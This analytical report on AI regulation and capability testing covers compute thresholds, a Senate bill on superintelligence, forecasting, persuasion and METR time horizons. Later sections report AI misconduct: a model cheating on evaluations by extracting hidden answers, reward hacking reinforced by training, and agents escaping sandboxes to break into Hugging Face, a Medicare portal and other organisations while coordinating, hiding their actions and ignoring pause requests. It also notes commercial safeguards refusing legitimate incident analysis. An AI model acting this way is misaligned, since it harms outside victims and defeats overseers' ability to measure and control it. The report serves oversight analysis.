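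The same percentages matter much more for V4-Pro, because its main training run came just under the EU's threshold. If later stages made up even 10% of its total training compute, that total would be about 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold.

The state laws count fine-tuning towards a model's total computation, but someone who adapts another company's model becomes a frontier developer only if they use enough computation themselves. A small firm could take an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, remove its safety training for a few hundred dollars, and still not be a frontier developer.

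### Why training compute has become a weaker guide

The 10²⁶ threshold was a rough guess from the start. It also appeared in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had found models above that threshold especially likely to cause a catastrophe. The bill's supporters wanted to cover the generation of models after GPT-4, and 10²⁶ seemed about right.

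In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, one of the reasoning models that have weakened the link between training compute and capability. It also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. Within months, its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

A second difficulty is deciding what to count. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, the main training run took about 99% of the total, so the rest hardly mattered. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, has since made the later stages much larger. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several other questions that a law would have to answer:

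- Does the computation used to generate artificial training data count?
- If a run fails and restarts from an earlier point, does the wasted part count?
- If a model keeps learning after release, is all its use also training?
- If a covered model invents a more efficient design, is a smaller model built on that design covered as well?

The first question could decide whether the model in the worked example is covered. If the developer had used a larger model to write its training text, and this had taken 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total would be either 3.6 × 10²⁵ or 10.6 × 10²⁵, depending on whether that compute counts. Only the second figure is above the American threshold. The state laws mention the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but not the compute used to make the data. Two states with identical statutes could therefore disagree about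 whether the model is covered.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect frontier models to pass any compute threshold lawmakers set today, so they worry less that a fixed threshold will keep missing the largest models than that it will eventually cover many ordinary companies. Regulators with few technical staff would then have to spread their attention across all of them.

### Testing capabilities or regulating companies

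Ball and Ramakrishnan thought in 2025 that the obvious alternative, testing for the dangerous capability itself, was premature because experts disagreed about which properties were dangerous and how to measure them. Those properties also tend to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. More basically, Ball and Ramakrishnan think an early law should help governments find out what the dangers are, which it can't do if it applies only after someone has proved them.

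That objection has weakened for some capabilities. OpenAI was confident enough in its hacking tests to rate Astra as Critical and restrict its release, so a legal trigger based on hacking ability looks more practical than it did in 2025. No developer has equally convincing tests for persuasion or long-term planning. The timing problem also remains, because Astra had to be built before anyone could test it.

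Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate the company. The rules might apply to developers whose annual spending on AI research or computation passes a threshold, which would cover perhaps five to ten American firms. American law already treats banks and insurers this way because their products change too quickly to regulate each one separately. A company knows its own budget, so it could tell in advance whether it was covered. Companies could also have duties that go beyond individual models, such as protecting valuable algorithms from theft or watching for employees who might sabotage safety-critical systems.

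The state laws already depend partly on the company, since they consider its revenue. But they also require a very large model, so a rich developer with a series of small, highly capable models could fall outside them. A test based on spending alone would cover that developer, as well as a start-up with $2 billion and no customers. It would not cover a small firm that strips the safeguards from somebody else's model. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that this test would replace every other rule, and they leave open how strict the duties should be.

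Regulating companies has another advantage if the concern is strategic power. A developer can count how many copies of its closed models are running and see what they are doing inside the company, which no test of a single model reveals. But the trigger measures how much a developer spends rather than how much power its AI has, so a regulator would still have to ask the developer for that information.

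### The Senate bill that defines superintelligence

No American law uses an AI system's power to determine whether a rule applies. The nearest attempt at a definition is in the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, three characteristics: it can work effectively by itself for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives, it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains, and it may be able to change its own functions "in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

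The second characteristic is what most people would call AGI, since it only requires the AI to match humans. The third is closer to strategic power because it concerns whether people could stay in charge, but it covers only AI that escapes their control by altering itself. It would exclude an AI that outmanoeuvred governments through persuasion and money without altering itself, but might include a much weaker agent that was roughly as capable as a human at most tasks and could retrain itself to ignore a monitor. The bill also doesn't specify whether the humans in the comparison are individuals or organised groups.

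These flaws matter less because none of the bill's duties depend on the definition. The duties apply to anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million per day.

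The definition of superintelligence only guides what the programme studies. Its staff would help Congress judge whether AI could reach that level or escape human control, and would propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization". A loose definition is good enough for deciding what to investigate, but it would be a poor basis for a fine. The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" would be even worse for that purpose, because it includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. A chatbot that wrote 300 words when its operator had asked for 200 would arguably count.

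The senators introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the commerce committee the same day. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no later action. The bill will lapse in January 2027, when a new Congress begins, unless both houses pass it first.

### Can a law ban an outcome?

Tegmark's proposal to refuse licences for uncontrollable AI would require a definition that determines who breaks the law. The simplest approach is to define it by outcome, for example by banning any AI system that could cause human extinction, but lawyers would have good reasons to object. The prosecutor would have to prove what the system could do before it did it, because a trial afterwards would be too late to prevent the harm. The developer would bring experts who disagreed, and the court would have no agreed test for choosing between them. Companies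 also need to know in advance what is illegal, especially if their executives could go to prison.

Avoidance is a greater problem for a ban on dangerous AI than in most areas of law. A government can lose some revenue to tax avoidance and still collect the rest, but a ban on systems that could kill everyone might fail completely if a single company got round it. A lawyer drafting the ban would therefore prohibit measurable steps towards that outcome, as arms control does. Under an international agreement on missile exports, countries take particular care over missiles that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km, and nuclear inspectors treat about 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a bomb. For AI, the law might limit computation, or ban systems that pass tests of their ability to copy themselves to new machines or acquire resources on a large scale.

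The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks because physics determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nothing comparable makes a model dangerous at 10²⁶ training operations. Testing whether a system can copy itself would be closer to the real concern, but a system could pass that test without being powerful enough to threaten anyone.

Precise rules also have loopholes, as with the Soviet weapon that technically never entered orbit. A ban that covered only computation and self-copying would permit a system that was dangerous in some way nobody had listed. Broad standards can cover such cases, and courts routinely apply them when they ask whether someone took reasonable care. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties, and would have used compute to determine which developers had that duty. But it would have punished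 carelessness that led to harm, which is easier to judge than whether an untested system could end humanity.

A statute could combine the two approaches by naming the outcome as its purpose, letting a regulator set and update the measurable limits, and requiring a developer near those limits to prove that its system is safe. The lawyer's objection still holds for criminal penalties, which should depend on the limits, not the outcome. A ban on strategically superhuman AI could follow the same pattern, but the regulator would need tests that distinguish such a system from one that is merely very good at its job.

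## Where do the systems of 2026 fall, and can the tests show it?

A test for strategically superhuman AI would have to cover the main skills of strategic action: predicting the world, influencing people, and planning and gathering resources over long periods. In 2026, AI systems roughly matched the best human forecasters and were more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. They were much less reliable at long, open-ended work. Nobody has tested these skills together against people organised to resist, so placing a system in a tier still takes a lot of guesswork.

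### AI forecasters catch up with the best humans

Forecasting tournaments are a good test of prediction because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due, so a model can't have memorised them. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

AI systems improved quickly over the next few months. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that they had matched "superforecasters", the best human forecasters. An older study had found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. On 5 September, an AI beat hundreds of entrants to win the seasonal Metaculus Cup, the first AI to do so, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence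 now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Parity here means only that the difference between AI and human scores was not statistically significant. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) also compares the tournament results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. Its author works with Preseen, a company whose AI came third in the spring cup, so he has no obvious reason to downplay the results.

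The best forecasting systems are usually more than a single model. Start-ups combine language models from several companies, have them research different parts of a question, and let them debate the answer. One start-up also gives its AI paywalled data. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these specialised systems. A regulator who tested only the general model would underestimate what others could build with it.

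Tournament questions are also typically about whether something will happen, such as a party winning the next election. They mostly leave out conditional questions, such as how that win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Strategy depends on conditional forecasts, because an agent choosing between two plans has to compare what would happen under each. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year ago, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

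Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a strategist. If a party tends to win when the economy is already weakening, a crash may be more likely after it wins, even though its victory doesn't cause the crash. An agent that mistook this correlation for causation might spend money trying to change the election result, which wouldn't prevent the crash.

### Persuading people better than debate champions

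*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the experiments on political attitudes, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared them with people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

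| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 human debaters, including four world champions, chose the policies that everyone would argue about, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Across the experiments with the public and the debaters, no individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

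The last experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. An operator could therefore remove much of the advantage by restricting how fast and how much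 a system writes, but one who wanted to win an argument would have little reason to.

These effects largely faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect. The difference in donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were also volunteers talking to a stranger, and they heard only one side, whereas in an election campaign the other side responds. The study didn't test delegation or coalition building, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they recruited.

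### Week-long tasks and weak judgement

The best-known evidence on long tasks comes from METR, which measures a model's "time horizon". METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The set that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or longer.

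Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, has a time horizon of about 12 hours. But its horizon for an 80% success rate is only about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Suppose a plan has ten 70-minute steps, each of which has to succeed, and nobody corrects any mistakes. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the whole plan works about 11% of the time:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

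The 12-hour figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 61 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) explains that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to locate its limit. He quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy."

On 20 November, METR published new results using longer tasks in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reported that the length of task the best models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year.

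The models did much worse when METR tested their judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Strategic decisions can rarely be checked this way, since a general or chief executive may wait years to learn whether a decision was right.

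Time horizons leave out other parts of strategy too. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways its original tasks differed from real work. None of the tasks involved competing or cooperating with other agents. Few required a model to use a limited resource efficiently, and few carried a heavy penalty for a single mistake. A strategist facing a capable opponent has to deal with all three at once.

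### Gaining resources

METR has also tested how well models turn money into results, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human would achieve the same improvement. The AI is the better buy only below that budget. METR roughly estimated that human contributors spend $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

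Six models could each spend up to $10,000 on improving a program that people had already optimised heavily. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made the program about 1% and 1.5% faster. So even the best models were better value than humans on this task only when budgets were small. All six were older than Astra, so a newer model might do better.

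Prediction markets give some evidence of AI systems making money. FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, let its system bet on the market Kalshi and gained 6% on $100,000 between June and the autumn, a small sum over a short period. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but that is weak evidence about AI because people noticed him only after he had won. Nobody has shown an AI system building up the resources of a large company by itself.

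### What developers report about AI-led research

Developers' own measurements come from real work, which makes them a useful complement to tests. They are also self-reported, and each company chooses what to count. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without human help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
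| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depends on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis.

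These figures are hard to reconcile with a time horizon of a working week. If agents succeed less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, their horizon for this work is probably around three hours or less, which is under a tenth of a 40-hour week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's data that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. Some of the gap may come from the way OpenAI counts success, since a task the agent would have finished could count as a failure if a researcher steps in early. But real work is also messier than a test, and Naam's explanation fits METR's findings about judgement.

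Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. Yet by Anthropic's figures, its models were improving only about twice as fast as a year earlier. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, or AI may speed up coding but not the other steps in building a model.

Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that estimate. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing the details could help others go faster, but he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, which also notes METR's conclusion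 that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

### Why the results don't add up to one tier

Someone who looked only at the persuasion results might call the best systems superhuman, while someone who looked only at OpenAI's research tasks would conclude that they need close supervision. A regulator would have to decide how to combine such uneven skills. Using the highest rating, as Toh and Jain's access scheme does, would put the systems in a high tier for their persuasion, while using the lowest would put them in a low tier for their judgement. An average would need weights, which nobody has worked out.

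Rating a system by its lowest score makes some sense, because an agent that is very persuasive but can't keep to a plan will waste much of its influence. But people can supply the missing skill. A campaign manager could set the strategy and leave the conversations to thousands of copies of a model, and together they might be far more powerful than either alone.

None of these tests measures success against organised human opposition, which is the bigger gap. Tournament forecasters don't try to stop one another from being right. The debaters and the AI spoke to different participants, so they never argued directly. AISI's simulated company network had no active defenders. Prediction markets come a little closer because traders compete for the same money, but the other traders aren't working together against the AI.

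A better test might pit an AI system with a budget and a goal against an experienced team paid to stop it. The team could freeze the system's simulated bank accounts, warn the people it contacted and change tactics when it adapted. Such a test would be expensive, and a realistic version might have to last for months, during which a developer could release a stronger model.

The best public systems of 2026 probably belong in the low-power tier when they act alone, and in the intermediate tier when people supply direction, money and access. The evidence doesn't support putting them in the high-power tier, since an agent that fails to finish most half-day tasks without help is unlikely to out-plan a government for years. But this judgement is based on average performance, and the July attack on Hugging Face suggests that a group of agents can sometimes do better than that.

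This judgement also covers only systems that outsiders can use. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's speed-up came from unreleased internal models. Public models also change quickly. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November, so many of the results above already describe older models.

### Three time horizons for one model

Even a single skill can be hard to score. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats such attempts:

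| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

An estimate of 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of both, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Leaving out the attempts in which Sol cheated doesn't give a precise estimate either, because it removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. If a law set its threshold at 40 hours, Sol would fall below it by METR's usual method and above it by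 either of the other two methods.

How to count cheating depends on what the regulator wants to know. Counting it as failure makes sense for a company that wants honest work, but it can underestimate a model that might have solved the task legitimately. Cheating is informative about strategic power, because finding and exploiting a flaw in the testers' software takes a skill that would help a system against real opponents. That still wouldn't justify the 270-hour figure, since stealing the answer to a long task doesn't show that a model can do the task. A regulator could report successful cheating as a separate result.

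METR didn't consider any of the three figures reliable. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. Some of those scores came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review METR's post and could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. It welcomes the arrangement as an experiment but warns the public not to treat such an evaluation as formal oversight.

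### The software around the model

Even without any dispute about cheating, a score can change a great deal with the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember or use. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

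ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The alternative uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. These preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations so that it can keep using earlier work. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". The 99.9% score also cost less than the 62.7% score, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

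The standard harness is the fairer way to compare companies' models because every model runs under the same conditions. But a regulator who wants to know what a system can do with adequate tools should pay more attention to the 99.9% score, which comes from a setup closer to how a developer or customer would run the system.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI had already tripled Sol's score in July by preserving its reasoning and compressing long conversations, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

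The improvement doesn't have to come from the developer. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running AI agents, claims to have raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95% with its own harness. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, so it deserves less weight than ARC Prize's measurements. If it is roughly right, a model could score below a 50% threshold at release and far above it once someone published a better harness. A legal test would therefore have to specify the harness, use the best one available, and be repeated when better ones appeared.

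A near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence of strategic power, because a system could master every game without having to win over an ally or outlast a rival. ARC Prize points out that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

### Missing one model or wrongly flagging ten

Any test of a system's tier will make mistakes, and a regulator has to choose which kind to risk. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a regulator tests 100 models and that 5 of them truly belong in the top tier. The test catches 80% of those 5 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 95. On average, the results would be:

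| | Test flags the model | Test clears the model |
|---|---|---|
| Truly in the top tier (5 models) | 4 | 1 |
| Not in the top tier (95 models) | 9.5 | 85.5 |

The test correctly flags 4 of the 5 top-tier models but wrongly flags 9 or 10 others. Only about 30% of the flagged models therefore belong in the top tier, even though the test classifies most models correctly. Wrong flags outnumber correct ones because there are far more models outside the top tier than in it.

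Suppose the regulator made the test more cautious, so that it caught 95% of the top-tier models but wrongly flagged 30% of the rest. On average, it would miss 0.25 models instead of 1, but it would wrongly flag 28.5 instead of 9.5. That is 19 more false alarms to avoid 0.75 of a miss, or about 25 for each miss avoided. The cautious test is worth using only if missing a top-tier model does more than about 25 times as much harm as wrongly flagging an ordinary one.

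Whether the regulator should use the cautious test depends on what happens to a flagged model. If the developer only has to run more tests and improve its security, a false alarm may take a few weeks and some money. A missed model that could outmanoeuvre governments might do irreversible harm, particularly if its weights were public. In that case, the regulator should prefer false alarms to missed models. But if a flag means a permanent ban, the cautious test would block nearly 30 harmless products to catch about 5 dangerous ones. Developers would fight such a rule, and officials might start ignoring flags that are usually wrong.

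A regulator can avoid much of this conflict by testing in two stages. The cautious test would flag about 33 models, which would face moderate duties while the regulator examined them more closely. If a second test had the original error rates, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would confirm about 4 of the top-tier models and wrongly confirm about 3 ordinary ones. Only those 7 would face the strictest rules. A dangerous model that the second test missed would still have to meet the moderate duties.

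In practice, the two tests' mistakes might well be related. A weak harness could hide the same ability in both tests, and models can behave differently when they detect a test. The model that both tests missed might then be the most capable of the five.

The mix of errors would also shift as models improved. If 50 of the 100 models belonged in the top tier, the original test would flag 40 of them and wrongly flag 5 others. About 89% of its flags would be right, but 10 of the 55 models it cleared would belong in the top tier.

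## Can systems weaker than humans be kept under control?

AI agents broke into other organisations' computers several times in 2026. The damage was limited in the best-documented cases, which fits the claim that people can control AI systems weaker than themselves. But developers often discovered the break-ins weeks or months late, and some victims didn't know about them until a developer told them. Controlling a weak system still requires someone to notice what it is doing and act, although it is easier to stop than a strong one.

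### Why weakness should make control easier

A system can only do harm with the skills, resources and access it has. Suppose a company lets a mediocre AI agent spend up to $10,000 and edit the files in one folder. If the agent goes wrong, it can waste the money and ruin the files. To do anything worse, it would have to get more money or access by tricking people who are better at strategy than it is. Those people can refuse its requests, investigate, and take back what they gave it. This argument doesn't depend on the agent's aims, since even an agent that wanted to cause a disaster would lack the means.

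Operators can apply the argument without knowing exactly how capable a system is. For example, a company that can't tell whether its agent would empty a bank account can choose not to connect it to one. Stix and colleagues favour limits on access and permissions partly because they don't think the study of capabilities is mature enough to base governance on.

People can also watch an AI system and switch it off. A closed model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud provider controls, so they can record what it does and stop every copy. An employer has less control over a dishonest employee, who can work for somebody else after being dismissed.

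Defenders have AI tools too. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack. Its own AI agents then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the intruders had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face had first tried leading commercial models for the analysis, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out and blocked the requests, so it had to run an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers.

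### Are AIs easier to steer than people?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that AI systems will probably be much easier to control than humans. He compares three ways of influencing someone: shaping what they see and hear, shaping what they learn, and altering their thinking directly.

A developer can try a thousand versions of an argument, offer or threat on the same model and keep only the one that works, and the model need not have any record of the other attempts. An employer can't do this with an employee. Parents and schools control a small part of what a child learns from, while a developer can choose all of a model's training data, decide what to reward, and test the result in millions of situations. Direct intervention is also cruder with people. Pope's example is getting someone drunk to make them more agreeable. Researchers can alter a model's internal workings as they please,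 and the model has no legal right to refuse.

Pope also expects research on controlling AI to progress faster than research on controlling people. After each experiment, a researcher can restore the model to its exact original state and try something else. A successful method works on every copy of the model. Nobody would pay $50 million to control one person perfectly, but a company running 100,000 copies of a model would be spending only $500 per copy.

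When GPT-4 was OpenAI's latest model, Pope thought it plausible that AIs were already about as controllable as people. He saw this as only partly good news, because obedient AI could help governments and rich companies concentrate power.

The events of 2026 support his point about inspection. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched billions of old runs and read the reasoning its agents had written as they worked, which no employer could do with its staff's thoughts. His point about training looks weaker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software. It broke into the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that training may have reinforced such behaviour and so contributed to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI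 fully controlled the reward but still rewarded cheating, because its grading didn't catch how the agent had got the answer.

Pope doesn't count jailbreaks as evidence against his view. He thinks that a model that a user has persuaded to ignore its developer's rules is still under control, but by the user rather than the developer. That may be a fair description of the model, but the user could still use it to harm people.

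### The break-ins of 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and didn't intend them to have internet access. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, mostly to try to pass the test. An unreleased research model did most of this. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that, according to METR and Redwood Research, roughly 700 agents acted together and often tried to hide what they had done.

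The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data and credentials. Axios reported that they also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public. It caught and contained the attack before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents gained nothing from the attack, because OpenAI wasn't using the stricter grading method they were trying to satisfy.

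The attack prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected.

At one organisation, Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It identified the target as real and continued. In another test, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's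 application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public medical spending as part of an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, the agent broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that weren't public, and it left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

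| Incident | Break-in began | Developer found out | Victim found out | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19–20 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |
| Anthropic's three organisations | April at the earliest | 23–24 July | 27 July or later, from Anthropic | One model stopped by itself; the registry's automatic checks removed the package; nobody interrupted the other attack |
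| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September, from OpenAI | Nobody interrupted it |

Nobody noticed the Medicare breach for almost eight weeks, and OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell the government. It emailed a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody dealt with the message for about a day and a half. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, adds that the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. The government's investigation is also meant to find out why its own systems missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

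Anthropic's first review also missed a fourth breach, which an early version of Opus 4.6 had committed in January. The breach went unnoticed until August, and Anthropic disclosed it in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

### How a weak system can escape control

People won't necessarily control a system just because it is weaker than capable humans. There are at least four reasons they might not, and the 2026 incidents are good evidence for two of them.

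**Misuse by people.** The argument that weaker systems can be controlled rests only on what a system can do with its own resources, but a person who misuses it adds money, contacts and a plan. A model that could never organise a fraud might still write 10,000 convincing messages for someone who can. The victims then face a human and an AI together, and the person in charge doesn't want to switch the AI off. The developer of a closed model can sometimes step in, as Anthropic did when it detected and disrupted a spying operation that used its AI. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that criminals continually look for ways round its safeguards. The 2026 break-ins are weak evidence about this problem, because nobody had asked the agents to attack those organisations.

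**Many copies acting together.** Each copy of a model can be weaker than a capable person while the whole group is stronger. Large numbers also make rare failures likely. If each of 1,000 copies independently had a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule during a task, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If the copies can communicate, one that succeeds can share its method with the rest. This happened at OpenAI, where agents shared ways of reaching the internet, divided up the tasks and continued what others had left unfinished. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI concluded that pooling their work made the agents far more capable than any one would have been alone.

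The group was also disorganised. Agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, and Hugging Face shut them out within about two days. Still, a regulator who had rated one agent in isolation would have badly underestimated the threat to Hugging Face. The attack is hard to use as a test of whether people can control low-power systems, because the group may have belonged in the intermediate tier.

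**Released weights.** After the July attack, OpenAI isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible. If it had already released them, Hugging Face could still have blocked the intruders, but anyone with enough computing power could have started again with the same model. All three incidents involved closed models, but OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

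Open weights can also help defenders, as they did when Hugging Face needed a model that would examine the attack. An open model that is weaker than its opponents may therefore do little harm overall if defenders use it well. But if a government later decides it misjudged the balance, it can't recall the model.

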